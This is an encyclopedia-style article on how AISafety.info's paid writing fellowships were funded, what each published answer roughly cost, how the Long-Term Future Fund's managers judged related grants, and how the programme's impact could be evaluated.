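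The site was still active in early 2026. Alignment Research Feed, which gathers new writing on the subject, lists an AISafety.info answer on representation theorems dated 26 February. A copy of the front page from 20 March, in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, has a much simpler design than the one readers criticised in 2023. It opens with two short statements, that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and that it could lead to human extinction, and offers more explanation to anyone surprised or unconvinced. The page also includes the chatbot, with "Are AIs conscious?", a question from the May 2023 list, among its suggestions. Specialists and volunteers maintain the site, and at the top of the page they asked visitors to take a three-minute survey to help set the project's priorities.

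## What the programmes cost and how funders judged them

### Who paid, and for what

In its autumn 2023 funding application, AISafety.info reported having received about $100,000 for its writing fellowships. It said about $46,000 came from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, whose offer had started the programme, and about $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of a group of effective altruist grant-makers called EA Funds.

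The LTFF's own records confirm its share, a grant of $54,962 to Miles that the fund approved in March 2023 for "additional fellows" (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). The LTFF was therefore enlarging a programme that already had a funder. Applications for the first round closed that month, so the money could have paid for extra places in the first round, the second, or both.

The LTFF explained its reasoning for only a few of the 327 grants in that report, and the fellowship's was not among them. Approval alone is a weak sign of quality, because over those 16 months the LTFF accepted half of the applications that passed its initial screening. But the fellowship did meet the higher standard the LTFF had adopted at the end of 2022, which would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants it made earlier that year.

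The application also mentioned $75,000 that Lightspeed Grants had offered for another fellowship. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which published Lightspeed's awards alongside its own, listed $99,000 for "Stampy's AI Safety Info", with $75,000 of it in the first of two instalments. The matching $75,000 suggests that Lightspeed kept its offer and later added $24,000. However, the list shows only awards, so it doesn't confirm that the project received the money, and it describes the purpose only as to be announced.

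Lightspeed separately awarded $97,000 to "Miles AI Safety Info", again without stating a purpose. The team had asked Lightspeed for a larger sum to pay developers, but Lightspeed had not accepted the request by autumn. The $97,000 may have partly funded that request, but this is a guess. The team had also recently applied to Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. No decision on that application seems to be public.

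Later grants went to the site as a whole. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $60,000 in 2024. In 2026 it recommended $162,000, half from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and half from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and separately listed another $26,000 from Tallinn.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | About $46,000 | Fellowships | Received by autumn 2023 |
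| LTFF | $54,962 | Additional fellows | Approved in March 2023 and received by autumn |
| Lightspeed Grants | $99,000 | $75,000 offered for another fellowship; the rest not stated | Awarded; payment not confirmed |
| Lightspeed Grants | $97,000 | Not stated | Awarded; payment not confirmed |
| Lightspeed Grants | Not stated | Developers | Not accepted by autumn 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Not stated | Applied for in 2023; outcome unknown |
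| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 | General support | Recommended in 2024 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $162,000, plus $26,000 listed separately | General support | Recommended in 2026 |

The $75,000 would have covered ten three-month stipends, enough for two rounds of five fellows. There is no sign of a third round, so a donor would reasonably ask what the money paid for. The team could also have spent the later general grants on new fellowships but apparently chose not to. It might have had a low opinion of the fellowships, or it might have needed developers more.

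### What an answer cost

The team does not seem to have published a budget, but the advertised terms give the main direct costs. Five fellows at $2,500 a month for three months cost $37,500, so two rounds of that size would cost $75,000. Prizes came to $2,200 per write-a-thon, or $6,600 for all three. If the prizes came out of the same $101,000, about $19,000 was left, which could have paid for two more fellows in the second round, somebody to lead them, or administration.

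The monthly lists for April and May 2023 contain 46 answers, not counting the separate set on how to help. Five stipends for those two months come to $25,000, which gives a rough estimate of $540 per answer. Dividing $100,000 by the 280 answers live in October gives about $360.

Neither figure is a true unit cost. The first, $540, depends on the number of fellows, which the team did not report for that spring. It would be about $330 with three fellows and about $870 with eight, the number the LTFF's money would have made possible. Including the 20 answers on how to help would reduce the $540 to about $380.

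The figure of $540 per answer also seems odd because, at the fellows' pay of a little over $14 an hour, it equals nearly 38 hours of work for an answer that usually ran to a few paragraphs. Some answers needed a lot of reading, but the fellows must have spent much of their time on other work that the lists mostly leave out, such as revising old answers, commenting on other people's drafts and starting drafts that nobody had yet finished. A budget of $540 per answer would include pay for that work.

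The $360 figure, by contrast, understates the cost of each new answer, because the 280 answers include some that volunteers wrote before anyone was paid. If volunteers had already finished half of them, the fellowship money produced 140 new answers at about $720 each. Some of the money also paid for improvements to the older answers, which a count of new answers doesn't include.

Both estimates treat volunteers' time as free. Developers, reviewers and unsuccessful applicants did unpaid work that the programme needed. At the fellows' hourly rate, even the 72 hours the four Norwegian students spent on the wiki would have cost about $1,000. A group without a community of volunteers would have to pay for much more of this work.

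Write-a-thons may have cost less per answer than the fellowships, but the team did not report how many entries it published. If an event led to five published answers, the prizes would have cost $440 per answer. Fellows or volunteers also had to edit the entries, so a fair comparison would count their time.

The fellowships were inexpensive in terms of monthly pay, which is easier to compare. In the same period, according to Bergal and colleagues, the LTFF gave Liam Carroll $8,000 for six weeks of writing blog posts that explained a mathematical theory of learning to computer scientists. It gave David Udell $100,000 for a year of distillation and alignment research, which would have paid for 40 months of fellowship work.

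Carroll and Udell had more specialised tasks, so the lower rate isn't necessarily better value. Readers found mistakes in the fellows' answers that a specialist would have noticed quickly. At $100 an hour, one hour of expert checking for each of the 46 answers would have cost $4,600, less than a fifth of the stipends for those two months. A programme that hires generalists would probably benefit more from paying for this checking than from paying another writer.

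### What the LTFF thought of the wider work

The LTFF explained its views more fully in a later report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which discussed two grants that each funded AISafety.info along with other projects. One was a one-year grant of $121,575 to Miles, of which $71,000 was his stipend and about $50,000 was for contractors and other expenses. It covered videos, podcast appearances, help for researchers in explaining their work, an online community and the FAQ.

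The fund thought highly of the videos. They typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, and as far as Zhang knew, many of the researchers whose ideas they presented were happy with them. The fund considered Miles's other projects less successful, though Zhang acknowledged that this was hard to judge, partly because some of the work, such as advice to researchers, was private. The fund manager who led the investigation still thought the other projects were significantly more valuable than the LTFF's weakest grants, and so worth funding.

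This is modest praise for a group of projects that included the site, but Miles's channel was a demanding comparison, since a single video could reach more people than the site did in several months. The team was also counting on a video to bring the site its main audience. Zhang noted that Miles had not published a video for about a year, and counted this against the grant. The delay also meant that the fellows' work was ready before the larger audience arrived.

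Fund managers disagreed more about the other grant. The LTFF gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, the group whose volunteers built EigenKarma, to maintain about 15 projects, including AISafety.info, for a year. The manager who led the investigation strongly supported the grant, but two others who studied it closely were not convinced that it met the fund's standard.

Supporters argued that the group's websites helped people find their way into AI safety and had been surprisingly popular. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund managers, was excited about the grant, though not especially enthusiastic about any single project. He had heard of many people the group had helped, and believed that good infrastructure work often consists of small, scattered favours that are hard to document. One example was plex's help with moderating Miles's Discord server, where the fellows also worked.

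The critics worried that the group was doing too many things at once. The grant paid for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time workers, or about one month of labour per project over the year. Volunteers could add to that, but it is very little for a reference site with hundreds of answers. The critics also questioned the quality of the group's output and feared that it might leave newcomers unimpressed with AI safety. This concern is especially relevant to AISafety.info, which was meant for newcomers, although Zhang and colleagues did not say which projects the critics had in mind.

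The managers voted to approve the grant but did not publish the vote count. The LTFF generally leans towards funding a project when one manager is very excited about it and the rest are more neutral, on the theory that one person's strong enthusiasm is better than mild agreement at identifying the rare grant that achieves a great deal.

The vote covered a bundle of about 15 projects and came months after the second fellowship had begun, and the managers published no opinion on whether paying writers had worked. Citing the grant as an endorsement of the fellowships, or the critics as evidence against them, is therefore reading too much into it.

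The site's funders were not fully independent of one another. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Lightspeed had about five evaluators, and Tallinn was its main funder. Habryka, who took part in the LTFF's decision, was also a contact for Lightspeed applicants. Tallinn funded the site's 2024 grant and part of its 2026 grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed more than $760,000 from Tallinn for the LTFF in 2023. Like the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund favours projects that excite at least one evaluator. The funders' repeated grants show that some well-informed people kept supporting the site, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent endorsements.

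### What an impact evaluation would need

None of the funders appears to have published an estimate of how outcomes would have differed without the fellowships. This is common in the field. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, examined 17 training and career programmes and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims, and only one published a full cost per outcome. The 17 included Apart Research, AISafety.info's partner for the June write-a-thon, but not AISafety.info itself.

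Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether a programme helped its participants or chose people who would have succeeded anyway. Thomas-Walters pointed to MATS, a large research training programme, where 30 per cent of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated may well have found another way into the field. The same doubt applies to AISafety.info, which chose its first fellows from people who had already written or edited for it unpaid. It also applies to the later career of markov, the best-documented success among the fellows.

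When a participant gets a job in the field, the field may not gain, because the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. In that case, the programme has mainly changed who got the job. Checking this would require asking employers, and none of the 17 programmes reported doing so.

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who narrowly missed out. Assessors can't reliably tell these applicants apart, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. The suggested measure is whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which public profiles often show. Programmes would first need the applicants' consent or another sound legal basis for using their data.

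For the second fellowship, 18 months had passed by the start of 2025, so the team could now compare fellows with rejected applicants if it kept its list of applicants. With only five to ten fellows, one person's career could change the result, so the team would do better to pool its data with other programmes. The rejected applicants had also practised on real answers and received feedback, so the comparison would measure only what the paid months added. It would underestimate the programme as a whole if the trial or the write-a-thon was good training.

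Responding to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that MATS's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, including people who would have got there eventually. An evaluator can allow for this by recording how long each applicant took to find a first job in the field. A harder problem to fix is that comparing borderline applicants will miss most of a programme's value if that value comes from its one or two best participants.

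Career data would cover only half of what the fellowships were for. To judge their effect on the site, the team would also need to estimate how many answers volunteers would have written without paid colleagues. The editing histories in Google Docs should show how much volunteers contributed before, during and after the paid rounds. A fall in volunteer work once the stipends began would support Friborg's warning about rewards, while a rise would suggest that paid editors made volunteering easier.

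Readers' understanding would be the easiest part to test. In its funding application, AISafety.info planned to use A/B testing, which shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors, to make its information easier to take in and share. The team could have shown some visitors a fellow's answer and others the older version, then asked both groups about the content. With 15,000 visitors a month, even a 2% response rate would give 300 replies. One question should be whether readers now think advanced AI would be hard to make safe, because the team feared people would learn only that it would be powerful.
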